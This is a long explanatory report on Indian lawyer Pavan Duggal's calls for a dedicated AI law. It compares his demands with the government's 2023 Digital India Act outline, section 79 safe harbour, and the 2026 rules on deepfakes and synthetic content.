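# Pavan Duggal on the proposed Digital India Act and its treatment of AI

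## The Information Technology Act and the plan to replace it

The Digital India Act is a law the Indian government proposed in 2022 to replace the Information Technology Act 2000 (the IT Act), India's main statute on electronic transactions, cybercrime and online platforms. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) outlined the replacement in March 2023 and listed artificial intelligence (AI) among its subjects. The outline is a set of slides, not a draft bill, and only a few lines of it concern AI.

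Pavan Duggal is an advocate at the Supreme Court of India who specialises in cyber law and AI law. His columnist page at NDTV, *Pavan Duggal*, lists 37 years of practice. According to LinkedIn's *Dr. Pavan Duggal* (2023), a profile he wrote himself, he has directed a conference on cyber law in New Delhi since 2014 and led the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub since June 2018. He also founded the International Commission on Cyber Security Law, according to Globethics' *Pavan Duggal*, and moderated a workshop on AI regulation for the UN's telecoms agency, according to ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation*. Posts at bodies he runs himself are better evidence of how long he has worked on the subject than of outside recognition. Still, reporters have an obvious reason to call him, because he practises before the court where opponents of India's platform rules have taken their case,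 and he took up AI law well before the current debate. His known statements on AI law are general and do not mention the Digital India Act, so his demands are not a commentary on the government's outline.

### A law for electronic commerce

Parliament wrote the IT Act to let business and government work without paper. The June 2000 text, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, cites a UN model law on electronic commerce as its basis. Section 4 lets an electronic file satisfy any legal requirement for writing, provided people can still open it later. Section 5 lets a digital signature, made with a pair of cryptographic keys, satisfy any legal requirement for a signature, and licensed certifying authorities vouch for the owner of each key. The Act also added a short list of offences, including hacking and publishing obscene material, and created adjudicating officers with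 a Cyber Appellate Tribunal above them. It mentions automation only briefly. Under section 11, a record sent by a system that someone programmed "to operate automatically" counts as that person's record, but the rule doesn't establish who is responsible for harm the message causes.

The original IT Act barely covered online platforms. Section 79 protected a "network service provider" from liability for other people's data only if the provider proved that it had no knowledge of the offence or had taken all due care to prevent it. The protection applied only to liability under the Act itself, so it did not protect a web host from a defamation suit.

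That changed with an amendment that Parliament passed in December 2008 and the president assented to on 5 February 2009 (CaseMine, *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008*, 2009). The amendment extended the protection in section 79 to liability under any Indian law. It also added offences such as cyberterrorism and the publication of private images, and gave the government wider powers to intercept data and block websites. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down one of the new offences, sending "offensive" messages under section 66A. The 2000 text had defined an intermediary in terms of electronic messages, and the amendment changed the definition to refer to electronic records. DeepStrat (2023), in a report on intermediary liability, mistakenly credits the amendment with India's first definition of the term.

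The third layer consists of rules made by the ministry rather than Parliament. The rules of February 2021 require platforms to tell users what they may not post and to comply quickly with takedown orders. Large social networks must also appoint a compliance officer, a contact person for the authorities and a grievance officer resident in India, and messaging services must be able to identify who first sent a message. An October 2022 amendment required platforms to respect users' free speech rights, and in January 2023 the government set up three committees to hear appeals against platforms' moderation decisions. Scroll.in's *The proposed Digital India Bill may change the internet* reports that critics have challenged the 2021 rules in the Supreme Court, partly on the ground that officials were writing law that belonged to Parliament. Critics later made the same complaint about the Digital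 India Act.

### How safe harbour works

Lawyers call the protection in section 79 "safe harbour". It covers an intermediary, meaning a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social network, search engine or marketplace. On the present text, which the UN Office on Drugs and Crime carries in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, a service keeps the protection if it meets four conditions:

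1. The content is "third party information", which the service handles in its capacity as an intermediary.
2. The service plays a passive part. Either it merely gives access to a system that carries or hosts what others put there, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains.
3. The service observes due diligence and follows the guidelines that the central government prescribes. The 2021 rules take effect through this condition.
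4. The service has not conspired in or abetted the unlawful act, and it promptly removes or disables unlawful material, without spoiling the evidence, once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it.

In its 2015 judgment, the Supreme Court read the last condition narrowly. A platform has to act on a court order or a government notice, but it does not have to act on a user's complaint alone.

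A service that fails in its due diligence loses the exemption and becomes liable for third-party information, according to Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a government guide to the statute. Losing the exemption does not itself bring a penalty, because a complainant or prosecutor must still show that the platform broke some other law, such as one on defamation or obscenity. The legal risk is still serious for a company that hosts millions of posts a day. In July 2021 the government declared that Twitter had lost its protection because it had not appointed the officers that the new rules required.

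Loss of safe harbour is also distinct from a blocking order. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes section 69A, under which the government can order blocking on specified grounds, from section 79, under which it sends notices about unlawful content. Section 79 notices have force because platforms that ignore them risk losing safe harbour.

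Officials and politicians have made more use of the threat of losing safe harbour in 2026. The ministry has considered a rule that would oblige intermediaries to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Each new advisory could then add to the due diligence condition. Section 79 does not make protection conditional on an apology, but in August a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's reels, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

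Section 79 fits generative AI badly. A chatbot composes its answers, so its operator will struggle to call them third-party information or to deny selecting what they contain. The operator could argue that the user's prompt starts the process, and section 79 does not settle the point. *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*, in Outlook Business, reports that in July 2026 the government was reviewing whether AI companies should have the protection. It quotes the software executive Manish Mohta's objection that AI systems "also actively create information".

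### The outline of 9 March 2023

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, said in February 2022 that India needed a modern digital law, and by April he was calling it the Digital India Act, according to SaveOurPrivacy's *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'*. He presented the plan in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023. The ministry released the slides the next day, according to Inc42's *Digital India Act*, and they remain the only official outline of the Act's contents.

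In *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) argues for replacing the IT Act because internet use has grown and intermediaries have become more varied. India had 5.5 million people online and one type of intermediary in 2000; by 2023 it had 850 million people online and many types. The ministry wanted a law that would help build a trillion-dollar digital economy by 2025–26, keep the internet "Open, Safe & Trusted and Accountable", and evolve through rules that officials could update. The new Act would be part of a framework with a data protection act, a data governance policy and amendments to the penal code.

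The slides cover a very wide range of subjects, including competition among app stores, addictive technology for children, spy-camera glasses, a right to digital inheritance and the delivery of public services. Apar Gupta, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in NDTV's *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023) that the proposed Act was "trying to do a lot of things at the same time".

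The ministry proposed separate rules for each class of intermediary: e-commerce, digital media, search engines, gaming, AI, video streaming, telecoms providers, advertising technology and large social networks. Including AI is odd because an AI developer poorly fits the idea of a conduit for other people's content, and the ministry did not explain the choice in its slides. On the same page, it asked, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?"

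The Leaflet's *Digital India Bill promises much, but concerns of executive overreach remain* quotes an interview in which the minister, Chandrasekhar, proposed to "do away with" section 79 safe harbour "completely". The law firm Khaitan & Co (2023) expected a milder change, in which each class of intermediary would keep its protection as long as it met duties specific to that class. Namrata Maheshwari of the digital rights group Access Now told Scroll.in that, without the protection, companies would probably over-censor and users would censor themselves.

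The government seems to have since moved closer to the milder version. In November 2026, it was weighing changes that could make platforms liable for algorithm-driven content, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that the proposal is at an early stage and needs Parliament's approval.

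The slides give more space to "user harm", the ministry's term for injuries people suffer online, than to AI. They contrast traditional harms such as hacking with newer ones: catfishing (luring someone with a false identity), doxxing (publishing someone's private details), stalking, trolling, gaslighting and phishing. Elsewhere they add revenge porn, cyber-flashing, cyber-bullying and salami slicing, a fraud that steals many amounts, each too small to notice. The slides' text does not mention deepfakes, though The Hindu reported that Chandrasekhar raised the subject.

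The list includes both serious crimes and bad manners, and the ministry did not define or rank the items. Chandrasekhar's stated aim was that content which is "currently legal but harmful is made illegal". Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024) quotes this remark and objects that each harm would need its own response. In an annex to its slides, the ministry faults the IT Act for lacking distinct approaches to harmful and to illegal content, but a law that made harmful content illegal would remove that distinction.

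The ministry saw an "urgent need" for a specialised body to settle disputes. It would deal with civil and criminal offences online, give people timely remedies and build a consistent case law. The minister also called for such a body, according to the official statement carried in SMEStreet's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar Holds Consultations with Stakeholders on Proposed Digital India Bill* (2023). The slides also include a dedicated inquiry agency.

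India had tried part of this before. The 2000 Act gave the Cyber Appellate Tribunal a six-month target for deciding appeals, and the government later merged the tribunal into the one for telecoms disputes. The slides do not explain why that arrangement fell short or whether the new body would be a court, which matters if it will try crimes.

### What the slides propose for AI

The central passage comes under online safety. It proposes "Definition and Regulation of hi-risk AI systems through legal, institutional quality testing framework". "High-risk" usually means that a system's failure or misuse could do serious harm, but the slides promise a definition without giving one. The framework's tasks would be:

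- to examine "regulatory models" and "algorithmic accountability";
- to carry out "zero-day threat & vulnerability assessment", a search for security flaws, including those that a system's maker does not yet know about;
- to examine AI-based ad targeting, content moderation and the like.

Other passages mention AI more briefly. The section on accountability calls for the ethical use of AI tools and for "Algorithmic transparency and periodic risk assessments by digital entities", a duty that would apply to many companies with no AI product. A list of users' rights includes rights against automated decision-making. By contrast, the section on the open internet calls for the law to "safeguard innovation" in AI, blockchain, quantum computing and many other areas.

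The slides leave most of the practical questions open. They do not specify whether the ministry, an independent laboratory or the developer would test a high-risk system. They also set no standard for passing and do not specify whether testing would come before or after release. They call for "deterrent, effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties" in general but attach none to AI. The wording is also ambiguous, because a framework that examines regulatory models could be a study of how to regulate as easily as a duty on developers. The ministry was more specific about spy-camera glasses, for which it wanted stringent regulation "before market entry", identity checks on buyers and criminal sanctions. The proposed index of the Act has a chapter called "Emerging Technologies, Risks and Guard Rails", but no slide sets out what would go in it.

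Lawyers speculated about the missing details. Khaitan & Co thought the Act might impose "rigorous requirements" on both developing and deploying AI, and pointed to AI's use in healthcare, banking and aviation, sectors that the slides do not mention. In April 2023, a month after the presentation, the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasts this statement with the line on high-risk systems. The simpler reading is that the ministry had listed the topic but had not yet decided what rules to propose, though the two statements can also be reconciled, since a few duties on dangerous systems inside a broader statute are not a law on the growth of AI.

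Even a finished Act might not have answered these questions. The ministry wanted principles in the statute and detail in later rules, which would have let officials set the tests for high-risk AI without a debate in Parliament. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Scroll.in that two other recent bills had given the executive this kind of discretion, and he expected the trend to continue.

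The slides put the "Draft Bill" second in a list of five steps, after a comparative study of other countries' laws and before consultations with experts and the public. Chandrasekhar declined to say when the bill would be introduced in Parliament, and The Hindu quoted him as saying of the consultation, "If it takes another five months, so be it." According to press reports at the time, a first draft was expected by July 2023. None had appeared by June 2024, when Index on Censorship wrote that there was no way of knowing which harms the Act would cover. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, still described the Act only in the wording of the slides.

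## What Duggal wants the law to do about AI

The closest Duggal is known to have come to discussing the Digital India Act was in November 2023, eight months after the outline, when he told the news agency IANS that "forthcoming legislation" should deal with intellectual property in AI. Ommcom News carried the interview as *Absence Of Dedicated Legal Framework A Challenge For AI Regulations* (2023). His other statements relate to the Act only indirectly, by criticising the IT Act.

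### From cyber law to an AI law

In August 2022 Duggal mainly wanted India to fix its cyber law. He gave the journalist Mahima Sharma eleven recommendations for making the country secure online, including a new cyber security statute, amendments to the IT Act and criminal liability for organisations that fail to report security breaches. In Sharma's *Trying to Launch The Indian Digital Rupee Without Addressing The Legalities*, AI comes up mainly in a list of new technologies, beside blockchain and quantum computing. This is only weak evidence that he thought an AI law unnecessary, because Sharma asked about other subjects, such as cybercrime, social media and crypto-assets. He also believed the government was planning to amend the IT Act, not replace it.

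The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 seems to have changed his emphasis. By April 2023 he was writing on LinkedIn of a "complete policy vacuum on AI". In the IANS interview that November, he called the period since ChatGPT "a different ball game altogether" and wanted the government to produce a legal framework for AI. He still accepted that the IT Act could apply to AI in a broad sense, because it covers computers, networks and electronic data.

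Duggal's public emphasis moved from general cyber law to AI between August 2022 and November 2023, and by 2025 he was asking for a dedicated AI framework. Digital Terminal's *Exclusive Chat with Dr. Pavan Duggal on AI’s Explosive Rise*, a 2025 conference interview, covers why India "urgently needs a dedicated legal framework for AI". In February 2026 he wrote in his Outlook India column, *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026), that "India needs a dedicated AI law." By July 2026 the IT ministry's top civil servant also thought it was probably time to look at separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

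In May 2026 Duggal was still asking for a cyber security law and still calling the government's 2013 cyber security policy a "paper tiger", as he had in 2022.

### A binding law and an authority to apply it

The best argument in Duggal's February 2026 column is that the companies that follow voluntary rules will mostly be the ones already inclined to be careful. Security, transparency and audits cost money, so if they are optional, the companies most likely to cause harm will skip them. Duggal thinks the problem is worse in India because of a business culture of "creative improvisation and regulatory workarounds". He made the same point in September 2026, arguing that people in India tend to act only when the law compels them, according to Chundawat's *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty* (2026).

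A binding law solves this problem only if someone enforces it, and Duggal's own account of cybercrime suggests enforcement could be weak. Indian law has included cybercrime offences since 2000, yet in 2022 he put the conviction rate below 1%.

Duggal wants an AI law to settle who is liable when a system causes harm. For example, a bank might refuse a loan on the advice of a model that one company built and another adapted. Duggal argues that unless the developer, the deployer or the user is clearly responsible, the victim has no meaningful recourse. The victim may also be unable to find out how the system reached its decision, and Duggal faults Indian law for not requiring an explanation.

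The column also lists AI legal personhood, the idea that an AI system could hold rights and duties, as an open question "central to any workable accountability framework". That seems too strong. Parliament could make developers and deployers liable for AI systems much as it makes manufacturers liable for defective goods, without treating software as a person. Personhood could even weaken accountability by letting a company blame a system that has no money to pay damages.

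Duggal proposed a National AI Accountability Authority in May 2026 at an event held by the business federation FICCI in New Delhi. According to The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, it would "make all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give effective remedies to people harmed by AI. In February he had asked for an authority to bring together work now spread across ministries. He did not specify whether it would license systems, fine companies or award compensation.

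Duggal also warned against over-regulation at the event and described, with apparent approval, trade bodies' wish for minimal regulation. This is consistent with his call for accountability if he means liability after harm has occurred, but not if the authority must vet every algorithm before release, since "all AI algorithms" would include spam filters.

Duggal told The Interview World at the same event that a new law must give "clear, enforceable remedies" to individuals harmed by AI systems and decisions. He thinks neither the IT Act nor the data protection act does this. He also welcomed the launch of the Global AI Harms Registry, which is meant to document AI harms from around the world as evidence for future policy. A registry could help lawmakers see which harms recur, provided someone checks the entries, but it would not give victims a legal claim against anyone.

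In September he went further and argued that people have "rights against AI", by analogy with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. In practice such rights would have to be enforced against a company or an official, because a court cannot order software to pay compensation.

### Deepfakes and other harms to users

In an undated interview with NDTV, Duggal called for a law making the use of deepfakes (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice) a punishable offence. In November 2023 he asked more generally for "appropriate deterrent punishments" for the misuse of AI. He said then that the ministry was instead using intermediary liability to make social media companies deal with deepfakes.

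A criminal offence would also be useful because it would reach the maker of a fake video, who can post it elsewhere after a platform removes it. But an offence of "using" deepfakes would be too broad, since film studios and satirists use the same techniques. The law would also have to require, for example, an intention to deceive or the lack of the subject's consent. According to his LinkedIn profile, Duggal prepared a petition for the society Common Cause against a similarly broad offence, section 66A, which criminalised sending "offensive" messages and has since been struck down.

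Enforcement is the other difficulty. In the 2022 interview, Duggal blamed the low conviction rate partly on the 2008 amendment to the IT Act, which made most cybercrimes bailable. He argued that suspects released on bail destroy the electronic evidence. He wanted special cybercrime courts with deadlines for deciding cases, and simpler rules for proving electronic evidence. Without changes like these, prosecutors would probably struggle with a deepfake offence as they do with existing cybercrimes.

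His other proposals on user harm are older and concern platforms more than AI. In 2022 he complained of trolling and routine threats of rape and murder, and wanted the IT Act amended to cover more social media crimes. He also wanted a "strong stand on intermediary liability", because he thought social media companies had enjoyed a "honeymoon period" between 2008 and the 2021 rules. By May 2026 he was asking schools to teach cyber law, cyber security and AI from the first year. He has an interest in that last proposal because he runs an online university that offers 37 courses on these subjects.

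### ChatGPT, AI agents and earlier technologies

Duggal gave his most detailed advice on a single AI product in *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 presentation to public auditors. He thought auditors could use ChatGPT to research the rules that apply to an audit or to suggest what to check. But because ChatGPT was "constantly hallucinating data", or presenting invented facts as true, he advised them not to rely on it for the audit itself until it was much more advanced. An auditor who relied on it and reached inaccurate conclusions would face the legal consequences, and biased output could lead to claims of discrimination.

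AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the advice on reliability is dated. The point about liability still holds, because a professional who signs an audit answers for it however good the model is. At least for regulated professions, this is a simple answer to the question of responsibility that he treats as unresolved in his 2026 column.

In the same slides, Duggal found no mature framework for auditing AI systems themselves and wanted the world's audit institutions to agree on common legal principles. His example of a working rule was a New York City law that requires companies providing AI for hiring decisions to obtain "bias audits". This is similar to the quality testing of high-risk systems that the ministry had proposed in March 2023, but more concrete because it specifies who must obtain the test and what the test is for.

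Duggal later turned to AI agents, systems that can take actions such as buying goods without a person approving each step. In February 2026 he described their legal status in India as "entirely undefined", including when they enter contracts. That overstates the gap a little, because section 11 of the IT Act already attributes automated messages to the person behind them. The rule works less well when an agent goes beyond its instructions, for instance by accepting a price its owner never authorised.

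By September, Duggal wanted India to lead on regulating agentic AI. He argued that no country had yet passed a law specifically on it, that Singapore had only voluntary guidelines, and that Indian rules could become the standard for the Global South. He considered the matter urgent partly because of a forecast that artificial general intelligence could arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027, with superintelligence following within a few years. The case for rules on agents does not depend on that forecast, since two businesses can end up in a dispute over an unauthorised purchase made by an ordinary program.

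His 2022 views on the metaverse and crypto-assets show the kind of regulation he tends to favour. For the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, he proposed a "minimal enabling regulatory approach" that would give legal recognition to the metaverse and users' avatars. He objected that the government had imposed a 30% tax on crypto-assets without settling their legal status, and he recommended learning from Malta, Belarus and Estonia. In both cases he wanted the law to recognise a new technology early and regulate it lightly. His AI proposals also seek legal clarity, though an authority over all algorithms would be much heavier regulation.

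### An approach made for India

Duggal has asked for a "customised" Indian approach to AI since at least November 2023, and in May 2026 he warned against blindly following foreign models. Other Indian commentators are more willing to borrow from abroad. The cyber lawyer Prashant Mali wants India to follow the European Union's lead "as soon as possible" with a similar law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Will The 'Digital India Act 2023' Replace The Information Technology Act*. Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) recommends the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI.

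Duggal and Pattanaik disagree less than it seems. Duggal also wants India to learn from other countries, and his February column lists the EU's Act among six foreign frameworks that provide a foundation India lacks. Pattanaik wants India to build on its own public digital infrastructure and avoid Europe's mistakes. He also wants the law to hold the state to the same standard as business, a demand that gets little attention in Duggal's proposals.

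Duggal gives good reasons for an Indian law, including the weakness of voluntary compliance and the example India could set for other developing countries. He is less clear about how its contents would differ from the EU's. Risk tiers would help his plan, because they would let the authority he proposes concentrate on dangerous systems and leave the rest alone. His most distinctive proposal concerns where companies keep Indians' data.

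### Foreign companies and data kept in India

Duggal's statements about foreign companies seem to conflict. He told The Interview World that national laws cannot work effectively beyond a country's borders, and that extending them abroad may not be the best solution. In the same interview, he said he wanted foreign platforms and AI providers to become "fully amenable to Indian law".

The statements are compatible if the difficulty is enforcement. Parliament can write a rule for a company in California, but an Indian court can't send officers there to inspect its servers. Data localisation, a requirement to store Indians' data on servers in India, would put part of the company's operations where the court can enforce its orders. A judge could order the company to preserve or disclose records without first asking a foreign government for help. Duggal's model is the Reserve Bank of India, the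 central bank, which requires companies to store Indians' financial data in the country. The looser data protection act allows transfers of personal data abroad, except to countries that the government prohibits.

Localisation would achieve less than Duggal expects. He worries that foreign governments and intelligence agencies have jurisdiction over data stored abroad, but American law can oblige an American company to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in India. Storing data in India would also make it easier for Indian agencies to obtain, and Duggal does not weigh that risk to users.

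A court would also need more than user data in an AI case. A company could keep a copy of every Indian user's chats in India while it trained and ran its model elsewhere. An Indian regulator could then read the dangerous advice a chatbot gave, but would still need the company's cooperation to find out why the chatbot gave it.

Localisation does not help against the anonymous maker of a deepfake in another country, or a developer with no business in India. For such cases, Duggal relies on an international agreement. He has wanted one since 2015, when he proposed a convention on cyber law and cyber security at a UN summit in Geneva. Under his plan, states would agree on minimum standards and enforce them, so India would not have to apply its own law abroad. He calls the opening of the UN's cybercrime convention for signature an important beginning. But that convention mainly concerns criminal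 investigations, so it would offer little to someone seeking compensation from an AI company.

Duggal acknowledges the obstacles to a treaty on AI. He describes states as deeply polarised, and thinks that mutual legal assistance treaties, which let one country request evidence from another, have largely failed to produce timely cooperation. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime over sovereignty concerns that he considers legitimate. An effective treaty on AI would raise the same concerns, because India would have to answer other countries' requests as well as make its own.

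His proposals therefore only partly resolve the conflict, mainly for foreign companies that do business in India. A simpler way to reach those companies would be to extend the 2021 rules' requirement for resident officers to AI providers. A court would then have someone to summon, wherever the company kept its data.

### The demands beside the 2023 outline

Most of Duggal's statements on AI came after MeitY presented its slides in March 2023, so comparing the two shows how much they overlap but not whether either influenced the other.

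| Duggal's demand | What the outline contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Special courts for cybercrime (2022) | A dedicated body for civil and criminal offences online, with timely remedies | Mostly met |
| Stricter liability for platforms (2022) | Separate rules for each class of intermediary, and the question of whether to keep safe harbour | Met in part |
| A cyber security law (2022, 2026) | Stronger penalties and more powers for CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, but no separate law | Met in part |
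| Legal status for crypto-assets and avatars (2022) | Support for innovation in blockchain and virtual reality, but nothing on legal status | Not covered |
| A dedicated AI law (2025, 2026) | A passage on high-risk AI within a general digital law | Met in part |
| A national AI authority (2026) | A dedicated inquiry agency, and a complaint that India lacks a coordinated regulator; neither is specific to AI | Met in part |
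| Remedies for people harmed by AI (2026) | A general right to redress and rights against automated decisions, but no rule on who pays | Met in part |
| A criminal offence for deepfakes (undated) | Amendments to the penal code for cybercrimes, with no mention of deepfakes | Not covered |
| Legal rules for AI agents (2026) | Support for innovation in autonomous systems | Not covered |
| An approach made for India (2023, 2026) | A study of other countries' laws, and a call for "Global Standard Cyber Laws" | Met in part |
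| Foreign AI providers answerable to Indian law (2026) | Duties for "significant digital operators", but no means of enforcing them abroad | Met in part |
| Data kept in India (2026) | Disclosure rules for companies that collect large amounts of data, but no duty to store it in India | Not covered |

The ministry's slides most closely match Duggal's 2022 demand for special courts, which was unrelated to AI. The largest gaps between the slides and his demands concern deepfakes, agents and the location of data. Timing may explain some of these gaps, since the ministry presented the slides little more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

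A full draft of the Digital India Act could have closed many of these gaps. Duggal's arguments support clear rules on liability more strongly than a separate statute, because a chapter of a larger Act could set the same rules and create the same authority. The advantage of a separate law is mainly practical, because Parliament could pass it without first settling the future of safe harbour, competition among app stores and the other issues in the ministry's slides.

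## Whether existing Indian law can deal with harm from AI

Duggal's case for a separate AI law depends on his claim, made to The Interview World in May 2026, that users "currently lack effective statutory remedies". Until early 2026 the government held that the IT Act, the data protection act, amended rules and voluntary guidelines were enough. The government's position is fairly convincing on the removal of fake videos, but weak on compensation and automated decisions.

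### The case for relying on existing law

The government's main argument is that its laws are technology-neutral. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a forged letter or a cloned voice, so Parliament does not need a new offence for each new tool. The IT ministry made this argument to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, according to the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The ministry added that AI companies must follow the data protection act, which carries penalties of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion). The home ministry told the committee that the authorities already use the IT Act against deepfake pornography and AI-generated phishing, but it gave no case numbers.

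The AI governance guidelines of November 2025 adopted this argument as policy. According to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee concluded that existing law could deal with much of the risk from AI. JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) explains that the guidelines therefore rely on current statutes and each sector's regulators. Their seven principles, or "sutras", are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

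Sector regulators have started to act. The securities regulator, SEBI, makes the firms it supervises solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, including tools they bought from someone else. According to Rai (2026) in *TRAI & AI*, the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI on 30 October 2026. A regulator that knows its industry can often write more precise rules than Parliament could for every industry at once.

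The government also feared that an early statute would hold back innovation. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in December 2025 that he preferred to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to" (The Week, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, 2025). Statutory definitions can soon go out of date, and compliance costs are harder for a start-up to bear than for a multinational. Rules are also quicker to change than statutes. The ministry went from draft to final rules on synthetic content in under four months, while the Digital India Act had gone nearly three years without a published draft.

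The Economic Times' *India's deepfake fix* argues that better enforcement of existing offences would curb deepfake harms more effectively than new deepfake laws. This is a good answer to demands for new offences, including Duggal's, but a weaker one where existing law gives the victim no right that could be enforced.

### The 2026 IT rules

The ministry first tried to control deepfakes through advisories in December 2023 and March 2024, but these lacked the force of rules, as The Wire's *India needs a law to govern generative AI* points out. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes the rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, which apply only to intermediaries, as India's first binding obligations specific to AI.

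The rules cover "synthetically generated information". JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) sets out the definition. It covers audio, images and video that someone has created or altered by computer, that appear real, and that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for the real thing. A chatbot's written answers generally fall outside it. The ministry also excluded:

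- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning;
- good-faith documents, training materials and illustrative or hypothetical content, unless they result in a false document or record;
- changes made only for purposes such as accessibility, translation or search, which leave the underlying content intact.

Services that let people make or spread synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to block illegal kinds, including forged documents, intimate images published without consent and deceptive impersonations. They must label the rest prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that includes an identifier for the tool that made the content. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer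 and make sure synthetic content is labelled.

The ministry's October 2025 draft would have required a label covering at least 10% of an image or an audio clip's duration. The final rules only require the label to be easy to notice. By July 2026 the ministry was proposing labels that stay on screen throughout a video, according to The Pioneer.

The rules also give platforms much less time to act, as MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, explains:

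| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or authorised government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another complaint seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

JSA says the two-hour limit applies to law-enforcement requests. The ministry's account is more reliable, because the ministry wrote the rule and also described it to the parliamentary committee as a procedure for complaints.

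### Duggal's doubts about compliance

Duggal calls the labelling rule a constructive step but thinks weak enforcement has severely undermined it. He argues that companies have little incentive to comply without "meaningful legal consequences".

His objection is more convincing for labels than for removals. A company that ignores a removal order knows that a court or official expects a response. A missing label rarely gives anyone a reason to sue, so the threat of losing safe harbour is weak. Section 45 of the IT Act allows a penalty of up to ₹100,000 for breaking a rule that has no penalty of its own, but that amount is trivial for a large platform.

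There is little evidence on compliance. Duggal cited no figures when he spoke, about three months after the rules took effect, and the ministry's answers contain none. Older studies give him some support. JURIST's *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) called India's protections against deepfakes and intimate-image abuse "piecemeal, reactive, and under-enforced". *The Digital Mirage*, a 2025 journal study, found that poor detection technology, disputes over jurisdiction and a lack of institutional capacity hampered enforcement. Both predate the 2026 rules, which may have improved the situation.

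### A cloned face and voice

Suppose a fraudster copies a financial adviser's public videos and clones her face and voice. He posts a new video on a large social network in which she seems to recommend an investment scheme that does not exist. A viewer believes it and sends him money.

Section 66D of the IT Act, on cheating by impersonation using a computer, fits the case well. It carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to ₹100,000. Section 66C, on identity theft, carries the same maximum and covers the dishonest use of another person's password or other "unique identification feature", which a prosecutor could argue includes a face or voice. The sections on private and sexually explicit images do not apply. If a gang made the video, prosecutors could also use section 111 of the penal code, on organised crime, according to Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter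 Deepfakes and Digital Threats*. The deepfake offence that Duggal wants would add little here, because the difficulty is catching the fraudster.

The platform has two hours to remove the video after the adviser complains, or three hours after a court or an authorised official orders its removal. A label would not exempt the video from removal, because the rules prohibit deceptive impersonation. The platform may also disclose the uploader's identity to the adviser, and she can appeal to a government committee if the platform rejects her complaint.

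On paper, this is better than what some famous victims have obtained in court. In 2025 the Delhi High Court gave platforms 36 hours to remove deepfakes that showed the cardiologist Naresh Trehan promoting supposed cures, according to Mondaq's *The rising tide of deepfakes in India*. The rules then in force already gave victims of impersonation a 24-hour complaint procedure, yet the case still went to court. That suggests a short deadline may not be enough, especially when many anonymous accounts repost a video.

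If the network leaves the video up for a week, it risks losing safe harbour, its protection from liability for the video. The adviser could then sue the network for defamation or for the misuse of her identity, which Indian courts protect as part of "personality rights", but she would still have to prove her case. A criminal conviction for cheating is unlikely, because the network did not intend to deceive anyone. The viewer would have to show that the delay caused his loss, which he can't do if he paid in the first hour.

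The ministry relies on section 43A of the IT Act, which lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligent security for sensitive personal data causes them loss. An adjudicating officer can hear claims of up to ₹5 crore (₹50 million). But the fraudster copied public videos, so no company's security failed. Section 45 looks more useful, because it allows compensation of up to ₹1 million from a company that breaks a rule that carries no specific penalty. The adviser could try it against a network that missed the two-hour deadline, but the network would argue that the deadline is only a condition of safe harbour, not a separate duty. A criminal court could also order the fraudster to compensate his victims, if the police find him and he still has money.

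The government told Parliament that the data protection act can penalise deepfakes made from personal data without consent, according to The Tribune's *India well equipped to tackle evolving online harms, cyber crimes*. It probably could not do so in this case, because the act does not apply to data that people have made public themselves, and the adviser published the videos that the fraudster copied. The IT ministry presented that exclusion to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology as a benefit for AI research.

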